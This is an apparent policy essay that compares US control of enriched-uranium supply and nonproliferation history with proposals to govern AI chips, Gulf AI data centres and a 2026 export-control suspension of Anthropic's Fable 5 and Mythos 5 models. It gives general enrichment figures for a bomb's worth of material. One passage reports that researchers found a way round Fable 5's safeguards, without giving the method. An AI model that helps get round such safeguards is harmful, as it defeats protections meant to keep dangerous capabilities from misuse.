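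Sellers charge for enrichment in separative work units, which measure how much separating a plant does. A 1,000-megawatt reactor, which can power a city of a million people, needed about 100,000 units a year. Making the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a simple bomb takes only about 4,800 units. A plant big enough to fuel one such reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year. The United States could reduce this danger by selling fuel so cheaply and reliably that few countries wanted plants of their own.

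### Atoms for Peace and the American monopoly

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear material, a plan that became known as "Atoms for Peace". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States could supply the material to a foreign country once the two governments had signed an agreement for cooperation. The buyer had to guarantee that it would not use the material for any military purpose or pass it on without American consent.

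Agreements for power reactors also gave American inspectors access. From the 1960s the United States handed most of the inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments had founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

Some agreements were very restrictive. One that Israel signed in 1955 covered only research. Another, from 1969, let Iran hold no more than about 6 kilograms of American enriched uranium at a time, according to a 1975 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

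For about twenty years, Western buyers had almost no supplier of enriched uranium other than the United States. GAO still described it as the only country that sold enrichment abroad on a large scale. Britain and France had plants but needed the output at home. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the three American plants, promised to supply foreign customers for the whole life of a reactor, on essentially the same terms as American customers. The law tied its prices to its costs, and it did not use its position to raise them. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, this kind of self-restraint can preserve a supplier's power by giving buyers less reason to leave.

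### Closing the order book in 1974

In 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to sign contracts for at least ten years of supply, eight years before the first delivery. Customers who needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. European power companies showed little interest at first, partly because they hoped to buy from two new European suppliers, Urenco and Eurodif. But the oil crisis had led governments to plan more reactors, and doubts grew about whether Urenco would be ready in time. By the deadline the AEC had 33 requests from Western Europe.

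The AEC could fuel reactors with a combined capacity of about 320,000 megawatts at most. It had already signed contracts for 273,000, and the waiting requests came to another 91,000. On 9 June it stopped signing long-term contracts. It made an exception for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Richard Nixon had promised them fuel, and signed provisional contracts with them while American power companies waited.

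In August the AEC agreed to supply all 15 waiting American customers and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. It offered the other 45 customers contracts that would take effect only if regulators let American power stations reuse plutonium as fuel, which would have saved enriched uranium. Nixon promised that these customers would get their fuel in any case. The US government then took no more long-term orders for five years.

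Charles Montange, a lawyer who had advised uranium producers, argued in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (1986) that this decision forced foreign governments to build competing plants. It can't have been the only cause. British, Dutch and German partners had founded Urenco in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, and the French-led group Eurodif was planning its plant before the AEC stopped taking orders. The Soviet Union was also offering Western Europe and Japan slightly lower prices and more flexible terms. But the AEC's decision to stop taking orders gave undecided governments a strong reason to support the new plants. GAO warned at the time that the United States might lose the leverage of a dominant supplier, especially in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

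The expected shortage never came, because demand for nuclear power fell far below the AEC's forecast. American companies stopped ordering reactors after 1978. By 1985 the plants available to Western customers could produce 41.5 million separative work units a year, while customers needed about 22 million. The United States, which had turned customers away a decade earlier for lack of capacity, owned about three-quarters of the idle capacity.

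Before 1974, the United States supplied practically all the enrichment that Western countries bought abroad. Montange's figures imply that by 1985 it supplied a little under 60 per cent of total Western demand. Its plants could produce about 27 million units, but about 14.6 million of that capacity was idle, so they supplied about 12.4 million of the 22 million units demanded. The American share of sales to other countries was lower, because the total includes American power stations, which bought mostly from their own government. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the plants, was promising to charge no more than $135 a unit, while Urenco's costs were about $90. The last of the three American plants closed in 2013.

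### Tighter conditions after 1978

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. To keep buying American fuel, a country without nuclear weapons now had to accept IAEA inspections at all its nuclear facilities, including any it had built without American help. The law also set stricter terms for extracting plutonium from used American fuel. Some customers who had signed long contracts under easier rules now had to accept the stricter ones.

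In 1979 staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reported that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might rely more on themselves. Another NRC document lists four lost contracts with Germany and Spain, although the customers had cancelled or delayed those reactors anyway.

India refused to open all its facilities, and the United States stopped fuelling the Indian power station at Tarapur. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply it instead. The stricter condition did not change India's policy, but international inspections at Tarapur continued under the new supplier.

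### What outlasted the monopoly

Buyers still had to accept inspection after the United States lost its monopoly, because other suppliers came to require it too. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of records and inspections. A buyer that switched from the United States to Urenco therefore still faced inspection. France joined the treaty only in 1992, but from the mid-1970s it worked with the other main exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for sales.

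The suppliers did not cooperate perfectly. According to the article *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, exporters competed partly by offering weaker safeguards. According to a policy document held by the Ford Library, the United States had 70 per cent of world nuclear exports, including reactors, in the mid-1970s, but had been unable to talk Germany and France out of sales that could spread weapons material. Its large market share gave it influence over its own customers but much less over rival sellers.

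The inspection system also took a long time to build. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments did not settle on the IAEA's model inspection agreement until the agency was thirteen years old. By then the American monopoly had only a few years left.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, thinks the treaty has worked well. His paper *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* lists nine countries that probably did secret nuclear work after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up long before reaching a weapon. This seems too generous, because North Korea joined, later withdrew and built bombs. Jenkins gives most of the credit to members' wish to avoid arms races with their neighbours. Fuel supply probably deserves some credit too, because it made inspection a normal part of buying nuclear technology,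 but most of the countries it worked on had other reasons not to want a bomb.

### Kemp's study of centrifuges

A cheaper way to enrich uranium, the gas centrifuge, weakened control of supply further. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. In 1954 the United States opposed Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany, and in 1960 it and its allies agreed to keep the technology secret (Burr, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). A company working for the AEC nevertheless concluded that a small secret plant would not be very hard to build, even for a relatively undeveloped country (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*).

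In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, tested whether that warning had come true. He examined the history of centrifuge development in about 20 countries and the technical demands of the machines, and concluded that nearly any country could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical resources. Jenkins, citing the same study, says that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment plants with no outside help, and both figures are about two-thirds of the countries studied.

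A simple enrichment plant is enough for a weapons programme. Milan quotes Kemp's estimate that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that makes enough material for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Better centrifuges make the plant smaller. Urenco's early centrifuges each produced at most 1 separative work unit a year, and by 2004 its best were approaching 100. A plant producing 4,800 units a year would need at least 4,800 of the early machines but only about 50 of the later ones.

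In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Most countries that could have built bombs didn't, including Italy and Sweden, which had developed centrifuges. Kemp thinks they valued good relations with countries such as the United States more than a weapon, and he wants governments to focus more on why countries seek one.

Kemp doesn't want to abolish export controls. They can slow a country down, keep it from getting the best centrifuges, and hinder a badly organised programme such as Libya's. His study may also understate their effect, because it samples only countries with centrifuge programmes and leaves out any country that expected to fail and so never started one.

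### Three proposals to treat chips like uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute to uranium in detail. Miners dig up ore, and a plant enriches it to a low level for reactors or a high level for bombs. Similarly, factories make chips, and developers use them to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. In both cases, the process is expensive and hard to hide, and the product can be useful or dangerous. They admit that the parallel is inexact, because a chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium.

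They find the comparison encouraging because governments have managed nuclear risks fairly well for decades, with no case of nuclear terrorism. They suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. But they point out that nuclear controls grew out of political struggles and crises over many years, so governments that want rules in place before an AI crisis would have to do better.

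In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They mainly want to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would check that the chips were still in place by visiting data centres and using tamper-evident cameras. Owners would have to prove that they had taken obsolete chips out of use. These measures correspond to the part of nuclear control that keeps track of material, and a terrorist group could not gain access to chips by accepting conditions.

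Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an exchange much closer to Atoms for Peace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met international AI standards. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would help set the standards and check compliance. A country would have to make its developers report very large training runs, assess their risks, protect the models from theft and share the results of safety tests. A country that failed to comply would lose access to the chips until it did.

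Belfield proposes building the agreement in stages. Governments would begin with a registry of the best chips, which could work with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then add random audits to check that suppliers had not diverted chips, and later require features in the chips, such as a way to verify their location. Finally, they would make sales depend on the new agency's standards. They would use existing chip controls for enforcement.

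### Are there few enough producers?

Fewer companies make advanced chips than make nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. This concentration may not last, since the United States was once almost the only Western seller of enriched uranium and still lost its position.

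Kemp explains that centrifuges spread because the technology for making bomb material stayed the same while more and more countries became capable of using it. A 1960s centrifuge can still make it. The best chips improve every year, so the leading chip suppliers may keep their lead for longer than the American enrichment plants did. But this applies only to the best chips, and a country that is satisfied with older ones can make them much sooner, as China has.

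### Can inspectors count chips?

Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect its radiation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips give off no such radiation, so border officials can miss them more easily. Serial numbers and a registry would help, but only if owners report honestly or inspectors visit.

Chip inspectors, however, could tolerate much larger errors than nuclear inspectors, who have to worry about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A few missing AI chips are of little use for a training run that needs tens of thousands, and a data centre with that many chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Counting chips still doesn't reveal who is using them, since a customer in another country can rent them over the internet.

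### Is there a measurable danger threshold?

The share of uranium-235 is a good measure of danger because physics fixes what a bomb needs. Governments have used training compute in a similar way, and Belfield notes that 10^26 operations became a common threshold for extra scrutiny. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls by a factor of about six a year. A threshold of 10^26 can therefore miss capable models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train.

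Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it continues to cover only the largest models. This would keep compliance costs low, but it would also exempt models that were considered dangerous a few years earlier. To keep covering all models above a fixed level of danger, governments would have to lower the threshold instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that compute is still the best available guide, and cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and test scores. But that correlation covers fifteen orders of magnitude, and a trend can fit well over such a wide range and still be wrong by a factor of ten for a particular model. Compute works better as a trigger for testing a model than as a measure of whether it is dangerous.

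A trained model also creates a problem that has no close nuclear equivalent. Someone who downloads one can skip the expensive training and run it on far fewer chips, whereas someone who gets a bomb design still has to find the uranium. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a serious threat to any system of control based on chips. They propose stronger security and rules that take effect before dangerous models become widely available. They also suggest that controls on compute may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it, so governments should use that time to prepare.

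### Are there few civilian users?

In June 1974 the AEC's contracts covered 307 reactors, nearly all of which used the fuel to generate electricity. Banks, laboratories, hospitals and many others use AI chips, so withholding them does much more damage to ordinary business than withholding enriched uranium would. It is also harder to tell what a buyer intends to do with the chips.

Belfield would limit the rules to the most advanced data-centre chips, which he and his colleagues estimated at less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A country could also buy small quantities without joining. Most buyers would therefore avoid the paperwork, but many of them rent computing power from large data centres and would still be affected if their country lost access.

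### Would buyers accept the conditions?

Nuclear fuel buyers could accept the American terms without giving up what they wanted. A power station runs on uranium enriched to about 3 per cent, and its owner has no use for the 90 per cent used in weapons. In AI, the same ability may make a model both valuable and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Belfield's conditions would let countries train such models only if they accepted testing and security requirements, so a buyer would give up some speed and secrecy. Governments that already regulated their own developers might welcome rules that stopped other countries from undercutting them.

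Belfield considers three objections to his plan. The first two are that countries might smuggle chips or develop their own, and he replies that the existing controls already encourage both. In 2024 he thought that smuggling was small in scale and that self-sufficiency was years or decades away. His view on self-sufficiency looks less certain now that Huawei's chips run part of DeepSeek's live service, although Huawei still can't make enough of them. The third objection is that the plan might seem as unfair as the NPT, which lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others. Belfield accepts that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the plan, but argues that strict American controls will continue with or without an agreement.

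The other objection is that China would see the plan as hostile. Belfield answers that it offers China a way to regain access, which the export controls at the time did not. But in 2025 China turned down Nvidia's weakened chips, even though they came without international inspections. Better chips might tempt China more, but its AI industry would depend on a supplier that had changed the rules every year since 2022. European power companies made a similar complaint about American uranium in the 1970s.

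Belfield thinks the new agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The exchange would then apply mostly to countries that import chips and can't make good ones. The United States tried something similar with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but dropped it within months. Importers may still accept such terms while Huawei has few chips to spare, as European power companies signed American contracts while they waited for Urenco and Eurodif to start deliveries.

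## AI data centres and services abroad compared with oil concessions

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have accepted American conditions in exchange for AI chips. Their rulers once granted oil concessions to foreign companies and now want to host some of the world's largest AI data centres. Once the chips arrive, they are on the host's land, as the oil companies' wells were, so the host government could seize them. Many other countries have no such chips and use American AI over the internet, so the United States can cut them off within hours.

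### The Gulf data centres

The UAE has agreed a framework with the United States for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, and Humain, a Saudi state company, is aiming for 2.2 gigawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so the Emirati campus could hold roughly 3 to 4 million chips and Humain's sites 1.2 to 1.7 million. The United States had 14.3 million at the end of 2025, according to the CSIS projection.

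So far these are mostly plans. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. G42 is building the first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements to get the chips. G42 had already given up its Chinese technology under American pressure. This is one of the clearer cases of the US using its control of chips to win a concession, because Washington wanted something specific and got it. The UAE gave up fairly little, since Chinese suppliers offered worse chips. CSIS thinks that both Gulf states still see China as an alternative.

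The United States also needs the Gulf states, which have cheap energy and a great deal of money. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and that share may triple by 2028, but new power plants and grid connections are slow to build.

Shortly before the 2026 war with Iran, CSIS warned that the Gulf's data centres could become targets, as its oil facilities had. In 2019 drones hit two Saudi oil plants and disrupted nearly half of the country's production. Closing the Strait of Hormuz stopped tankers from exporting oil, but it would not stop data centres from serving customers abroad. They depend on undersea cables, though, and in 2024 damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

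### "Sovereign AI" and the oil concessions

Nvidia and other companies sell such projects as "sovereign AI", which Nvidia defines as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. In 2026 about 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026). About 70 per cent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually American.

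*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that these offers repeat features of the Middle Eastern oil concessions. The table gives its main comparisons.

| | Oil companies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Obtained exclusive rights over large territories | Ask hosts for land and electricity; Nvidia has urged Japan to generate more power |
| Technical terms | Used royalty formulas to turn disputes over control into questions of accounting | Offer "sovereignty controls", such as encryption, while still running the service |
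| Public image | Aramco described its work as an "Arabian-American Partnership" | Nvidia describes its work with governments as partnership |
| Training | Taught workers to be more productive, but seldom to run the industry | Train people on their own products; Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers in India |
| Technology | Kept most engineering and research abroad | Tie customers to their software |

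Nvidia's NeMo software is an example of the last point. Anyone can download it for free, but customers need a licence to use it in a commercial product, and licences start at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, the operator of a data centre with 35,000 chips would pay about $158 million a year on top of the cost of the chips.

Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies signed contracts to get something the host already had, while AI companies offer to bring something valuable with them. Oil companies also have to drill where the oil is, whereas AI companies can build data centres almost anywhere. Yew and colleagues reply that AI companies may still take something from the host, such as its electricity or the data its people produce, and that describing what the companies bring as a gift makes this harder to notice.

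The paper's evidence comes mostly from marketing. It draws on the posts that Nvidia had tagged "sovereign" on its blog up to December 2025, and on material from cloud companies and model developers. These sources show how the companies present their offers, but we would need the contracts to know what governments gave up. The paper doesn't show that any AI company has exclusive rights like D'Arcy's in Persia, and a government that buys from Nvidia this year can usually buy from another supplier next year.

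The comparison is stronger for training and technology. Oil-producing countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalised their industries, because local staff had mainly learned to operate the foreign companies' machines. Yew and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how much skill they gain. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on the training and wages they give Saudis and the research they do in the country. A government buying AI could ask whether its own engineers can run and change a model without the seller's tools.

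### Whether a host could seize the chips

Under Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain, a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has paid for something it can't take away. Data centres seem to fit this well, because the buildings, power supply and chips are all in the host country, whose police could quickly occupy the site.

A seized data centre loses value much faster than a seized oil field. Suppose a government seizes one of each, and both would earn $10 billion in the first year. The oil field might earn that much every year for thirty years, or $300 billion in total. If the price of computing power halves every two years, the data centre earns $7.1 billion in its second year and $2.5 billion in its fifth. If its chips then wear out, it has earned about $28 billion in total.

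A government that seized a data centre would need spare parts, models to run on the chips, and engineers to keep the site running. It would probably get no more American chips, including successors to the ones it had seized. Mossadegh's Iran faced a similar problem after it nationalised its oil industry, because it had no tankers to carry the oil. Chip suppliers release new chips every year or two, so a host country continues to need its supplier.

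The oil companies paid for their own wells, but Humain and G42 are putting their own countries' money into land, buildings and chips. If they own a half-finished campus that is useless without more American chips, the US government can raise its demands, and the host's terms get worse over time.

A host country could demand better terms without seizing anything, as Libya did with oil companies in 1970. If an American AI company had a quarter of its chips in one Gulf country and needed two years to build replacement sites, the host could demand a higher price for electricity, or free computing time for its own companies, and the AI company might well agree.

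The host's position would improve if chips got better more slowly, because seized chips would stay useful for longer. It would also improve if Huawei had good chips to spare, if local engineers could run everything, or if American developers had nowhere else to find power. The supplier keeps the advantage as long as each generation of chips is much better than the last and the governments that control the supply chain act together. For now, these conditions favour the supplier. Huawei can't make enough chips even for China, though the shortage of electricity in the United States gives the Gulf its strongest source of leverage.

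Owning a site does not protect against losing software that runs elsewhere. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concludes that hosting data centres in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a shutdown of American services. The council wrote this in June, just after the American government forced such a shutdown.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

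On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the export control laws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

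Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people, including Americans. Some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Businesses that used the models through another company's cloud service also lost access. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The company also said that government testers had found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

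In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein calls this the first time a government has enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

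The cut-off won concessions only from an American company. Washington demanded nothing from the foreign governments whose citizens lost access, so it was not coercing those governments.

### How other governments responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to "just accept this" and fail to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technological sovereignty at the European Commission, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe.

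G7 leaders met in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked Washington to share access, and promised more money for French AI in case it didn't. The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, which Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes as a compromise between the American restrictions and European pressure.

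Some observers thought the reaction went too far. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because it may have reflected a real security concern. He is probably right about the motive, since the order also affected Americans. But buyers respond to the risk of losing supply, whatever the motive. Japanese companies looked for other rare-earth suppliers after 2010 even though nobody could prove that Beijing had ordered an embargo.

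Kerry compares the episode to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance, made when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The government later made its surveillance more transparent, but Europeans continued to distrust American technology companies for years.

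The United States has also continued to influence who gets new models. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### A faster cut-off than oil, with closer substitutes

Unlike oil, a service cannot be stockpiled. After the 1973 embargo began, importers had some oil in storage and continued to receive shipments already at sea, whereas users of Fable 5 had no such reserve.

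They still had other models. A user who loses the newest model can switch to an older one the same day, but a country short of oil can't go back to oil it has already burned. Suppose a bank's security team can check 100 programs a day with the best model and 80 with the next best. Losing the best one would reduce its output by a fifth. If every American model stopped at once, the team might manage only 50, or have to rely on a Chinese service. The 50 highest-ranked models all come from the United States and China, so a ban on all American models would do far more damage than the one in June.

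Such a ban would also be expensive for the United States. The Arab producers of 1973 sold less oil but at a much higher price. An AI company that stops serving foreign customers loses their payments and may not win all of those customers back. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if someone could turn off access to them like a light.

The June cut-off showed that Washington can stop a service almost immediately. But it lasted less than three weeks and everyone expected it to end, so it provides no evidence about whether another government would change an important policy to get the service back.

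### Open-weight models as a substitute

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. A downloaded model is a stock, and its developer can't switch it off from abroad. CEPA argues that the June ban made such models more attractive to European and Asian customers, who were looking for less erratic suppliers.

The best of these models are now quite capable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, and British and American government institutes tested how well it could attack computer systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports their results, which also indicate how useful the model might be for defence.

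| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control through a known flaw in browser software (41 flaws) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole network (10 attempts) | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes turned off the closed models' safeguards for the tests, so these figures overstate how much help ordinary customers would get from those models. The gap is still large for the kind of work that made Washington restrict Fable 5. For many everyday uses, such as translating documents or writing simple software, it probably matters much less.

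A country also needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. At $30,000 per chip, that is about $2 million, which almost any government can afford. Serving a whole country would take many such groups of chips. Open-weight models therefore make a country less dependent on American AI services, but it still has to obtain the chips.

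The supply of new models is uncertain too. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. In July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and American companies lobbied for and against them. Neither government can delete copies that other countries have already stored, but a stored model falls behind as newer ones appear, as does a stock of chips that no one is adding to.

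### What states without frontier AI can do

*Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, advises most countries that have no leading AI developer not to try to create one. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the successor to a $1 billion model would cost $12 billion to train two years later. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

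They recommend cheaper protection. Important organisations should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model at home with enough chips to run it. These organisations should also practise switching, so that a withdrawal like the one in June would slow them down without stopping them. A government could build such a reserve for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and could adapt an open-weight model to its own language for less than $10 million.

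Woodward and Rogoyski also tell governments not to neglect ordinary computer security. Most attackers, including those who use AI, still get in through old software and weak passwords. Fixing these would almost certainly do more for a poor country's safety than training a model would.

Their other main proposal is to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Their example of satellite navigation suggests that promises may not be enough. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Most countries can't solve the problem by building their own AI models, because a leading model is out of date within months, whereas Galileo's job stays roughly the same from year to year.

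A US guarantee is more believable if the United States would lose something by breaking it. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML, and the Gulf states have it through their energy and money to invest. Governments without comparable leverage could bargain together, as Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, but they would have to stay united if Washington offered one of them better terms.
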